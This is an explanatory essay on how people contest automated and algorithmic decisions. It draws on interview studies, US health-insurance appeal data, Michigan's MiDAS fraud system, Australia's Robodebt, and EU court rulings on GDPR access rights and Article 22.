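*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses written submissions on eight voluntary principles for AI that the Australian government proposed in 2019. One principle promised people an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output. The government received more than 130 submissions and published 116. The researchers found 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress, and sorted the relevant passages into themes. Individuals wrote six of the 65 and community organisations four. Most of the rest came from companies, industry associations, universities and research institutes, so the study mainly records what organisations think affected people should get.

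For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, 16 of them in the Netherlands or Spain. The interviews concerned a scoring model that Amsterdam had designed but had not put into use by January 2024. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported an address, the model would estimate the probability of an illegal holiday rental, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate. The interviewers gave each participant a mock letter from the participant's own city. In it, the city said it had found that the home was illegally rented, gave a first warning, mentioned a future penalty of up to €21,750 and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. Participants then received a sheet describing the model.

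Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people with real applications and refusals, but officials had made the decisions without algorithms. In villages near Chennai, in southern India, they interviewed 20 members of the Irula, an Indigenous community, who were applying for a patta, the free land deed a family needs before it can build a house. They also interviewed two coordinators and a lawyer from a local charity, and six officials. Near Boston they interviewed six people who were applying for housing assistance or trying to keep it, along with two case managers, three lawyers and four housing authority staff. Their main conclusion is that people need helpers such as charities, lawyers and case managers. They recruited most of the applicants through these helpers, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone who gave up alone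 after the first refusal.

### The reason, the rule and the evidence

All 21 participants in the holiday-rental study, regardless of how much they knew about AI, first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They reasoned that they might have broken the rule, rented out the home with a licence, or never rented it out. The reason would tell them which of these the city had in mind, and so whether to accept the warning, send in the licence or contest the decision.

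The sheet instead gave them an explanation in the style of SHAP, a common technique that credits each input with a share of the score. The street code added 3.87 to the risk, an anonymous report 2.5, and the description of the property 0.95. "Don't give me these numbers," one participant said, and asked for the things they had "actually missed". Yurrita and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that the decision fits a norm. Participants wanted the justification, and many also wanted to read the underlying policy to check whether they had broken it. Carmen Arroyo lacked much the same information when she tried to dispute her son's background check.

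Interest in the model itself depended on what participants knew about AI. The researchers recruited seven people each with low, medium and high AI literacy, and found these tendencies:

| Participants | Information they thought they could use | What they would contest |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI literacy | The reason for the decision | Its correctness, the lack of proof, the policy behind it, the legality of using AI |
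| Medium literacy, or high literacy without experience of AI fairness | Also the data the system used | Also bias, discrimination and privacy |
| High literacy with experience of AI fairness | Also the score explanation, the model and its development | Also the weights, the choice of inputs, the model's robustness and the way the city built it |

Only two of the 21 worked on AI from a fairness perspective, so the last row reflects very few people. People with little AI knowledge mostly did not want to know how the model worked, because they could not see how they would use the answer. Even some of the technically trained said they were curious about the system but had no plan for using what they learned.

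Some interviewees began to question the system as well as its result, but only when they imagined never having rented out the home, which is hard to prove. In some real cases, people have to question the system from the start. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) recounts how seven teachers and their union in Houston challenged the use of an algorithmic performance score to end teachers' contracts, while the supplier kept its formula a trade secret. The teachers could not rebut the score with a licence or photograph, so they needed to know how the supplier had calculated it. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) takes from their case the aim of telling people enough to "meaningfully challenge" a decision.

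The Australian submissions also treated an explanation as necessary for contesting a decision, but few described what it should contain. Microsoft came closest, suggesting that one person may need to know why a model gave a certain output, while another may need to know how the wider system used it. Several submissions called for new laws to limit the trade-secret claims that keep such information from affected people.

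People also ask where to complain and who is responsible. Lyons and colleagues drew a sequence from the submissions in which a person learns that a decision exists and that she can contest it, gets an explanation, and finds a clear path to a review. No submission described that path, whether a form, a letter or a button. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2018 survey of 519 social media users by Myers West to show that the lack of a path is a practical problem. Some platforms offered no review, and many of the 230 users who appealed complained of missing instructions or of getting no answer. The survey covered a mix of human and automated moderation decisions.

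One holiday-rental participant said that if the city outsourced the system, the contractor would have to fix it, but the citizen would not know the contractor existed. The city should therefore take responsibility towards the citizen, they said. The hire-car customer would likewise need the hire company to take responsibility.

### A person who can change the decision

Most participants in the holiday-rental study preferred a human reviewer. They thought software could only repeat its result, whereas a person could deal with unclear situations and go beyond stock answers. They wanted the reviewer to listen, and many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI. The Australian submissions expressed similar views, and one claimed a right to a final decision by a person. Two academics wanted human review even when a person had made the original decision with AI assistance. National Australia Bank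 warned that a person who remakes a decision can introduce bias and may not reach the same result twice. Others raised concerns about fatigue, complacency and the volume of cases.

People may prefer human reviewers for reasons other than accuracy. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people want control over the process to improve their chance of a good outcome, and see a human as easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives more strongly preferred human review. If that explanation is right, a preference for human reviewers is weak evidence that they correct more mistakes.

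People's real dealings with officials were less reassuring than the ones they imagined. Karusala and colleagues report that human officials in the Indian villages demanded bribes to acknowledge an application or claimed never to have received it. Residents of one village said a council leader had pushed them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. The researchers conclude that a fair review depends on more than whether a person or an algorithm conducts it, and that having an advocate also matters.

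Access to evidence matters as well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a policy proposal, would guarantee reviewers access to the record, including material about the model when a case depends on it, and would set deadlines for an impartial second review. The hire firm's telephone clerk, who sees only the agent's half-page summary, would not meet this standard. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) tests language models that help staff decide appeals on an e-commerce platform. In 27 test cases, the 19 that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.9 investigative actions, against 2.0 in the other eight. More investigation may lead to reversals, but reviewers may also document more when they overrule a colleague, and 27 cases are not enough to separate the two explanations.

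Deadlines can help or harm people, depending on who has to meet them. One interviewee in the holiday-rental study did not care whether the period for objecting was 30 days or six weeks. Near Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer the housing authority, and the limit shut people out. One woman had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when she learned that the authority had removed her from the waiting list and she would have to reapply. Staff sent letters by certified mail, which proves delivery but is little use to someone who has moved or lives in a shelter. One employee chose on her own to wait a few extra days before sending a refusal to a shelter address.

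### Help from somebody else

The clearest evidence against the idea that information is what people need to contest a decision comes from a woman in the Boston study who successfully appealed the housing authority's refusal to give her priority status. She said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Her case manager understood the reason and guided her through the appeal. The woman had been reluctant to appeal because, as an immigrant from El Salvador, she did not want to cause trouble, and after winning she said she would not do it again.

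In this case the information had to reach someone other than the applicant who could use it. Helpers also knew how to phrase an argument. A Boston lawyer explained that tenants often have a good legal defence without knowing it, such as the right to a reasonable accommodation for a disability. A tenant at risk of losing her housing might apologise and promise that it will not happen again, whereas the lawyer would tell the hearing that she is in treatment and that her doctor will review her medication.

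The Indian coordinators went further and built their own record. They told families to copy and date each application before handing it in, and at every follow-up meeting they asked the official to sign and date the copy so that officials could no longer deny having received the application. When that failed, they filed requests under India's right-to-information law to find out where the file was.

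Many holiday-rental participants asked for an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge who could question the city on their behalf and would know of similar cases. They saw this helper as a way to offset the city's greater knowledge, and some expected not to need one if their first conversation with the city went well. Karusala and colleagues found that people needed help much earlier, with filling in forms, paying for transport and overcoming their fear of officials. All 21 holiday-rental interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, which probably explains part of the difference.

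Both studies found that people would rather challenge a system as a group. One interviewee would not try to discredit the city's AI alone, but would join a consortium if others got the same letter. Some thought that comparing cases could reveal repeated errors. A Boston lawyer was doing something like this against an algorithmic tenant-screening tool, the only example in that study that concerns an algorithm. Housing charities helped find tenants whom the tool had rejected. The legal team could then test which kinds of application the tool accepted, which no single tenant could do, and whether the landlords and the screening company answered appeals.

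### Who should do the work

Participants in the holiday-rental study valued the right to contest but resented having to use it. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for their time if the flag proved false. Several submissions to the Australian government made a similar point, and the accounting firm KPMG wanted organisations to look for harm themselves instead of waiting for victims to complain.

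Lyons and colleagues illustrate the danger with Australia's robodebt, an automated system that matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices for four years. By law the government had to prove each debt, but the notices pressed people to prove that they owed nothing. The system kept running even after some people won their cases at the administrative tribunal. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

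The interviewees wanted an early chance to speak. One holiday-rental participant proposed that the city contact a flagged person before sending any warning, discuss the reasons, and stop the system from flagging the person again if the flag was wrong. The Boston housing authority already did something similar for applicants whose criminal record might lead to a refusal. It sent them a letter inviting them to respond before it decided. But offering this chance by post was not enough. Few applicants replied, and a senior official wondered whether the letters had even arrived.

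### Building contestability in from the start

Legal and design scholars have proposed building such steps into the system itself, which the legal scholar Marco Almada calls contestability by design. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), Almada requires that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in an automated decision, for which they need both information and a channel for the request. He also wants a representative group of the people concerned to help design the system, so that they can dispute its assumptions before it acts on anyone. In the hire-car case, a customer in such a group might have asked why the agent never looks at the previous hirer's return photographs.

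Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the literature and drew from it five features of a contestable system and six practices for the organisation that runs it. Applied to the hire-car agent, the features might look like this:

- A built-in safeguard would stop the agent from charging anyone when the pick-up photograph is too poor to show the wheel.
- Interactive control would let the customer correct a fact or add her own photograph before the firm takes the money.
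- An explanation would name the clause, the measurement and the photographs.
- A request for human review would go to someone with authority to refund her.
- A tool for scrutiny would let her, or an outside body, examine how the system behaves.

The six practices include quality assurance before and after launch, risk mitigation, third-party oversight, and "agonistic" development, which treats disagreement among affected people as a useful part of design.

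These frameworks come from theory, and Yurrita and colleagues ran their interviews partly because nobody had checked the proposals against what affected people want. Much of the list fits their findings, but individual help with an appeal and compensation for wasted time are harder to find in it. Alfrink and colleagues also designed a hypothetical contestable system for the public sector and identified obstacles to running it, including overstretched civil servants and limited budgets. Yurrita and colleagues conclude from this that an authority may have to stop using its system if it can neither oversee it properly nor give people a real hearing.

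Kaminski and Urban, two American legal scholars, distinguish two ways the law could provide for contestation. A contestation rule sets out the notice, the deadlines and the form of a complaint in advance, while a contestation standard grants a right to contest and leaves the details for later. Under a standard, the hire firm could initially decide for itself what counts as an adequate review. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* adds that the burden of proof should fall on the organisation operating the AI.

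### What changes when the decision-maker is a language-model agent

A search of arXiv, the main archive for computer science preprints, found no study in which people contest a decision made by a language-model agent. The closest work tests software or examines the reviewing side. For example, *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website that shows the arguments a language model weighs in a yes-or-no question and lets a user dispute them.

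*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between descriptions whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Participants earned an average of £0.84 for about five minutes' work, or about £10.22 an hour. This method is good for comparing preferences among many people, but a poor guide to who would persist through months of unanswered letters. The holiday-rental interviews, which used an imagined case, have a related weakness. A few participants said they would not have read the sheet about the model if the interview had not required it, and some thought of objections to the system only after reading it. The themes from these interviews do not include fear of officials or missed letters, which are prominent in the Boston and Chennai accounts.

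A language model could easily supply the short, clear, personal reason that the interviewees asked for, with further detail for those who want it, but that reason could be true and still incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined 2,800 explanations from 20 language models for requests that a system had refused for more than one reason. Three other language models judged the explanations and gave 84 to 89 per cent of them a high rating for correctness. But those ratings barely separated the explanations that would have got the request allowed from those that would not, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked directly whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 0.97. The study tested recourse and involved no affected people, but the problem applies to contesting too, because a person who disproves the reason in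 her notice could still lose on another that nobody told her about.

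## How often people contest, and how often they win

Interviews show what people would want if they contested a decision, but not how many people do. The most complete counts come from American health insurance, because regulators require many insurers to publish their rates of refusal and reversal. The counts cover all refusals, whether made by a doctor, a clerk, a fixed rule or an AI model, and none lists the AI refusals separately.

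### Refusals by American health insurers

Many American insurers require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. The figures below cover three markets: Medicare Advantage, in which private companies provide the federal insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people; Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes; and the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplaces, where individuals buy their own plans.

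The newest figures, for 2025, are percentages that KFF, a health policy research organisation, collected from the largest insurers' websites for *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Figures for 2024 come from two KFF reports that use data insurers file with the federal government, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) and *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined refusals of care after a hospital stay by 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, which offer short-term nursing and therapy. Its *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations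 Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation, and Healthcare Dive reported how many of those refusals people appealed.

| Refusals | Share that people appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 67% | KFF |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 47% | KFF |
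| ACA marketplaces, prior authorization, 2025 | Not published | 43% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly | KFF |
| ACA marketplaces, claims for care already given, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | KFF |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | About a third | 43% | Healthcare Dive |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | About a third | 36% | HHS OIG |

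The share of appealed refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed fell from 80.7 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2025, but KFF calculated the two figures differently, so the drop does not show that insurers became stricter. For 2024, KFF pooled all the appeals, so companies that received many appeals counted most. For 2025, it averaged the six largest insurers' percentages, weighted by membership. This gave more weight to Kaiser Permanente, which reversed only 40 per cent of appealed refusals in 2025. Kaiser had barely affected the 2024 figure because its members appealed just 1.6 per cent of its refusals that year.

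Marketplace patients appealed 262,982 of roughly 85 million refused in-network claims, or about three in a thousand. The 85 million excludes claims that the insurer paid after the doctor's office corrected an error, such as a misspelt name, and resubmitted them. The mistakes that are easiest to fix may therefore never reach an appeal, which could help explain why insurers upheld 66 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed.

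People report a much higher rate of contesting. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published by the Commonwealth Fund in June 2026, describes a survey by SSRS of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65. Of these, 21 per cent said that an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year, and about half of those had challenged the refusal. The rate is higher partly because the survey counts people and the refusals they remember, and a respondent may regard a few telephone calls as a challenge, whereas the federal data count formal appeals claim by claim. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal.

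The survey respondents also had a lower success rate than the one in the Medicare Advantage figures. Among those who challenged a refusal of prior authorization, 30 per cent got the recommended care, a quarter got approval for a different kind of care, and a third got nothing. Of those who challenged a refusal to pay for care they had already received, a third got the bill reduced or cancelled.

The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, handled half of the skilled nursing requests that the inspector general examined. It refused 14 per cent of them, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. The nH Predict lawsuit centres on the company's model of that name, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that several large insurers have faced suits and congressional inquiries over AI tools in this kind of care. But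 the 97 per cent covers all of naviHealth's appealed refusals, and the inspector general's summary does not separate out those in which software played a part.

The other set comes from WISeR, a federal trial that began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI and other technology to review certain requests in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. According to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), the Washington Post reported that about 62 per cent of requests in Texas were approved initially, rising to 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed. This review is not an appeal, and the figures cover a short period in one state and do not show how much of the initial review the software did.

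### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

If insurers reverse four out of five refusals on appeal, it does not follow that four out of five of all refusals are wrong, because people appeal only some of them. A letter on WISeR published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026) mistakenly describes the 95 per cent in the nursing-facility figures as a share of all refusals. Insurers had reversed 95 per cent of the 18 per cent of refusals that people appealed, or about 17 per cent of all refusals.

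Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 refusals, and appeals run at about the 2024 Medicare Advantage rate. People appeal 115 and the insurer reverses 92. Nobody has looked again at the other 885. If e is the share of those 885 that were wrong, the number of wrong refusals is

W = 92 + 885e.

- If every refusal that people left alone was right, e = 0 and W = 92.
- If those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, e = 0.8 and W = 800.
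- If all of them were wrong, e = 1 and W = 977.

The appeal data are compatible with an error rate anywhere between 9 and 98 per cent. This range assumes that the insurer judged all 115 appeals correctly. If some of the 23 refusals it upheld were wrong, the upper limit rises. A reversal also does not always mean that the refusal was a mistake at the time. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor then supplied with the appeal.

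One would expect people, and especially doctors, to appeal their strongest cases, which would make e lower than 0.8. The figures for care after a hospital stay fit this, since the two kinds of care with more appeals had far lower success rates. The comparison between companies doesn't fit, because Kaiser's members appealed the smallest share of refusals in 2024, so their appeals should have been the strongest, yet Kaiser had the lowest reversal rate, at 51 per cent.

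The chance of winning also depends on who reviews the appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent body, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or the marketplaces. The inspector general has suggested that insurers review a first appeal more carefully when they know an outside reviewer may see it next.

Measuring e, the share of refusals that were wrong, requires examining refusals whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019, when insurers' clinical staff reviewed such requests. Coding experts checked the files, and physicians read the medical records in a subset of cases. They concluded that 13 per cent of the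 refusals should have been approvals under Medicare's rules. In 3 per cent of the refusals, the insurer had already corrected its mistake within three months, mostly after an appeal.

At those rates, 1,000 refusals would include 130 wrong ones, of which insurers had corrected 30. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of the refusals that people appealed, although an estimated 13 per cent of all refusals were wrong. That estimate comes from a small sample and is based on Medicare's coverage rules, while some insurers applied stricter criteria of their own, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan.

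The inspector general also found that the insurer reversed every wrong refusal in the sample that someone appealed. The difficulty for these patients was getting an appeal started.

### MiDAS: a count of the cases nobody appealed

The value of e can also be very high, as it was in Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees, so it was neither an AI agent nor a scoring model.

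The court sets out how an accusation proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what a claimant had told the agency, and flagged a discrepancy.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper.
3. If no answer came in time, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also stated that she had not meant to give false information.
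4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The claimant had 30 days to appeal, and the notices left out that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.
5. If she neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of her wages.

The burden of proof had in effect moved to the claimant, who lost by default if she did not reply. According to another opinion in the case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the questionnaire did not include the reason for the agency's suspicion. The consulting company CSG had advised the agency to explain that the employer's information pointed to an overpayment and to print the sum at stake. The agency adopted a new form that did neither and did not warn claimants that failing to reply meant a finding of fraud.

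After lawsuits and federal pressure, Michigan reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases. The State of Michigan reported that another 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, had ended in a penalty without an appeal. People had therefore contested only about 7 per cent of the total. Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone. The Associated Press (2017) had earlier reported an error rate of 93 per cent, based on the first 22,427 cases reviewed.

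Errors were less common when a human was involved, but still frequent. In the other 22,589 unappealed cases, MiDAS started the matter and then passed it to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44 per cent of them, according to SBAM, the Small Business Association of Michigan. Staff who decided cases could apply the same logic trees as the computer. Overall, 70 per cent of the unappealed findings were wrong, so e = 0.7 in the formula above. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the state promised $20.8 million in refunds.

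The most common cause of reversal was the averaging of quarterly wages. The agency had done this in 72 per cent of the reversals that the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) analyses. If someone worked for the first month of a quarter, then lost her job and drew benefits, averaging would make it seem that she had earned wages while receiving them. She could disprove this with her payslips if she knew that wages were the issue.

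Someone whose fraud finding is reversed may still owe money. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs in *Cahoo*, admitted she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. The agency charged her $32,748, of which $9,355 was the overpayment and nearly all the rest was penalty. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identifies, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for the people MiDAS accused, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

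### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt, another rule-based system, made the same averaging error on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. The welfare agency assesses benefits by the fortnight, but the tax office holds income figures for the whole year. Robodebt divided the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then had no income and claimed benefits in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and so to have a debt.

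The agency had fortnightly benefit records but no fortnightly record of earnings, so it asked people for old payslips or bank statements. If they had none, the agency kept the average. Unlike in the hire-car case, both sides might lack the decisive record, and its absence counted against the person accused.

When the Federal Court of Australia approved the class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Every debt based on averaging alone was legally invalid, because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. This result differs in kind from Michigan's 85 per cent, because the government refunded the money without working out what each person had earned, so nobody knows how many owed nothing.

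### What stops people from contesting

People may not know that a decision exists or that they can challenge it, or they may know both but lack the evidence behind it. The surveys mostly measure the first problem. In KFF's 2023 survey, 40 per cent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 per cent were unsure. Respondents to the Commonwealth Fund survey who had not appealed often doubted that they had the right, did not know whom to contact, or thought it would make no difference. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Common Medical Billing Errors Keep Many Americans From Care*, an earlier Commonwealth Fund survey found that 54 per cent of people who had not challenged a medical billing error were unsure they were allowed to.

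Getting evidence from the insurer seems to matter less for patients whose doctor helps them, because the doctor already holds the medical records and can often guess what the insurer wants to see. In one case from the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused to pay for radiation therapy because it had no prior authorization on file. The provider sent a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer found that its system had misread the dates, so nobody outside the company needed to see that system.

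Time, money and illness remain obstacles even for people who know their rights. Oscar, a participant in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, paid for his laboratory tests because he was busy and feared that an unpaid bill might hurt his credit record. Other participants said their doctors' offices had threatened to send their bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal. More than 60 per cent of the survey respondents who challenged a refused claim and got an answer had waited a month or longer.

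Yaver (2025), in *‘Rationing by inconvenience’*, argues that insurers count on people giving up. She opens with Jessica, a woman with a severe immune deficiency whose doctor had to ask her insurer to approve an expensive injection treatment. The people with the most to gain from an appeal are often the sickest. The rules can also add a financial risk. Under WISeR, an appeal is available only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim (DLA Piper, 2026), so someone must first accept the risk that Medicare will not pay. AI tools that draft appeals could cut the paperwork, but they would not remove that risk.

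In Michigan, the obstacles combined. The questionnaire gave claimants no reason for the suspicion, which is a failure of information in the second sense. But the agency posted Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire to an online account she no longer checked because she had stopped claiming benefits, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails. It sent Mendyk's to an address where she no longer lived. A full account of the evidence would not have reached either woman in time, though it might have helped the claimants who opened the form and ticked a box that the rules counted as a confession.

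Access to records probably improves people's chances of winning more than it increases the number who contest. This is an inference from surveys and individual cases, because neither the insurers nor Michigan varied what they sent people in a way that would isolate the effect of access. An experiment could measure this by sending half of a group of refused patients the usual notice and the other half the same notice plus the criterion and the evidence, then counting appeals and reversals.

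In a similar experiment on property tax in Dallas County, Texas, the economists Brad Nathan, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Alejandro Zentner mailed letters to homeowners and tracked who then protested the official valuation of their home. Unlike refused patients, who cannot look up their neighbours' refusals, homeowners can see the official valuations of neighbouring houses. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on decisions by AI agents.

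## Rights of access in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, lets anyone seek the evidence behind a decision without suing first, by asking a company or public body for the data it holds about them. The United Kingdom kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, so the hire-car customer can use it too, subject to some recent British changes. The court cases so far concern credit scores and software that manages drivers. Their reasoning probably extends to AI agents, but it does not always fit them well.

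### What a person can ask for

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right of access to their personal data. On request, an institution must confirm whether it processes data about the person, give her a copy, and tell her why it uses the data, where they came from and who has received them. It has one month to reply, which it can extend by two months for complex requests, and the first copy is free. She does not have to give a reason. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind courts in the member states, decided that a German patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

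Personal data covers much more than names and addresses. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data. It has since required companies to name the actual recipients of someone's data. It also held that a Finnish bank had to tell a customer when and why its staff had looked at his file, though generally not which employees had done so.

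| Item | Could the customer obtain it under Article 15? |
|---|---|
| Photographs from her own rental | Very probably, since the firm filed them under her booking and used them to charge her |
| The score of 0.81 | Probably, as an assessment with consequences for her |
| The language model's paragraph about her liability | Probably, by analogy with the examiner's comments |
| The names of the vendor and the model provider | Yes, if they received her data |
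| The threshold of 0.75 | Not as her data, but possibly as part of the logic of the decision |
| The previous hirer's return photographs | Doubtful |

The last row is a serious gap, because those photographs would win her the case. She could argue that they relate to her because they bear on what she owes, but the firm could reply that they are another customer's data. The right to access one's own data does not easily cover evidence that the institution should have considered but did not.

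Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making, at least for decisions that fall under Article 22. Much of the litigation has been about which decisions Article 22 covers.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An institution may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, she has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view, and contest the decision.

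Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In Allianz's Project Nemo, a claims professional approves each payout, so on paper Article 22 does not apply. European data protection authorities have long held that token human review does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But a refused claimant cannot check from outside whether the reviewer meets that standard.

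The Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it told her the result and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

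SCHUFA argued that it did not make the lending decision. If the Court had agreed, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the score, because the bank did not know how it was calculated. The Court instead held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks refused almost all consumer loan applicants whose scores were insufficient.

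The SCHUFA ruling concerned a scoring model, but an agent's run may have several points where one component relies heavily on another, such as the image-comparison score at step three of the hire-car run, or the summary that Nemo's audit agent writes for the claims professional. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, a human signature at the end would not take either system outside Article 22 if the person nearly always followed the software's output. The Court did not say how often a person must follow the output for this to apply, and an outsider would need the institution's own figures on how often staff depart from the recommendation.

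SCHUFA was a controller, meaning that it decided for itself why and how to use people's data. A vendor that only follows the hire firm's instructions is a processor. The firm then has to answer the customer's request and get whatever it needs from the vendor, so she would at least not have to work out which company holds which records.

### How much explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer insufficiently solvent. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check, and a federal court agreed that the company had not done so. But the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision took no action because it considered the company's information sufficient. That information indicated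 that the customer's credit standing was good, which contradicted the refusal. A Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" requires.

The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must let her check that the data are accurate and understand how the company used them, so that she can exercise her Article 22 rights.

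The Court's phrase "actually applied" matters more for agents than for credit scores, because an agent's steps vary from case to case. If the wording also applies to agents, the firm would have to tell this customer that the agent compared two photographs, one of them taken in the rain, and did not look at the previous return. The firm could not do this without a record of the run.

The Court was less helpful where it suggested that an institution might satisfy the duty by telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual explanation, with the weakness that Freiesleben and colleagues identified. An institution that replied this way could satisfy the Court and still leave her with little to argue from, although she could combine the explanation with the copy of her data.

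The Court held that a company claiming an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The hire firm's vendor could therefore ask for its threshold to stay confidential, but the authority or a court would decide. The weakness of this arrangement is that the customer may have to trust an official to notice a detail that would have helped her, in material she has never seen.

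### Uber and Ola

Ride-hailing drivers, most of them British, brought the fullest test of these rights in Amsterdam, with support from a drivers' union. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three connected cases in April 2023. They concerned software that matched drivers to passengers, set fares and flagged suspected fraud, but none of it was an AI agent.

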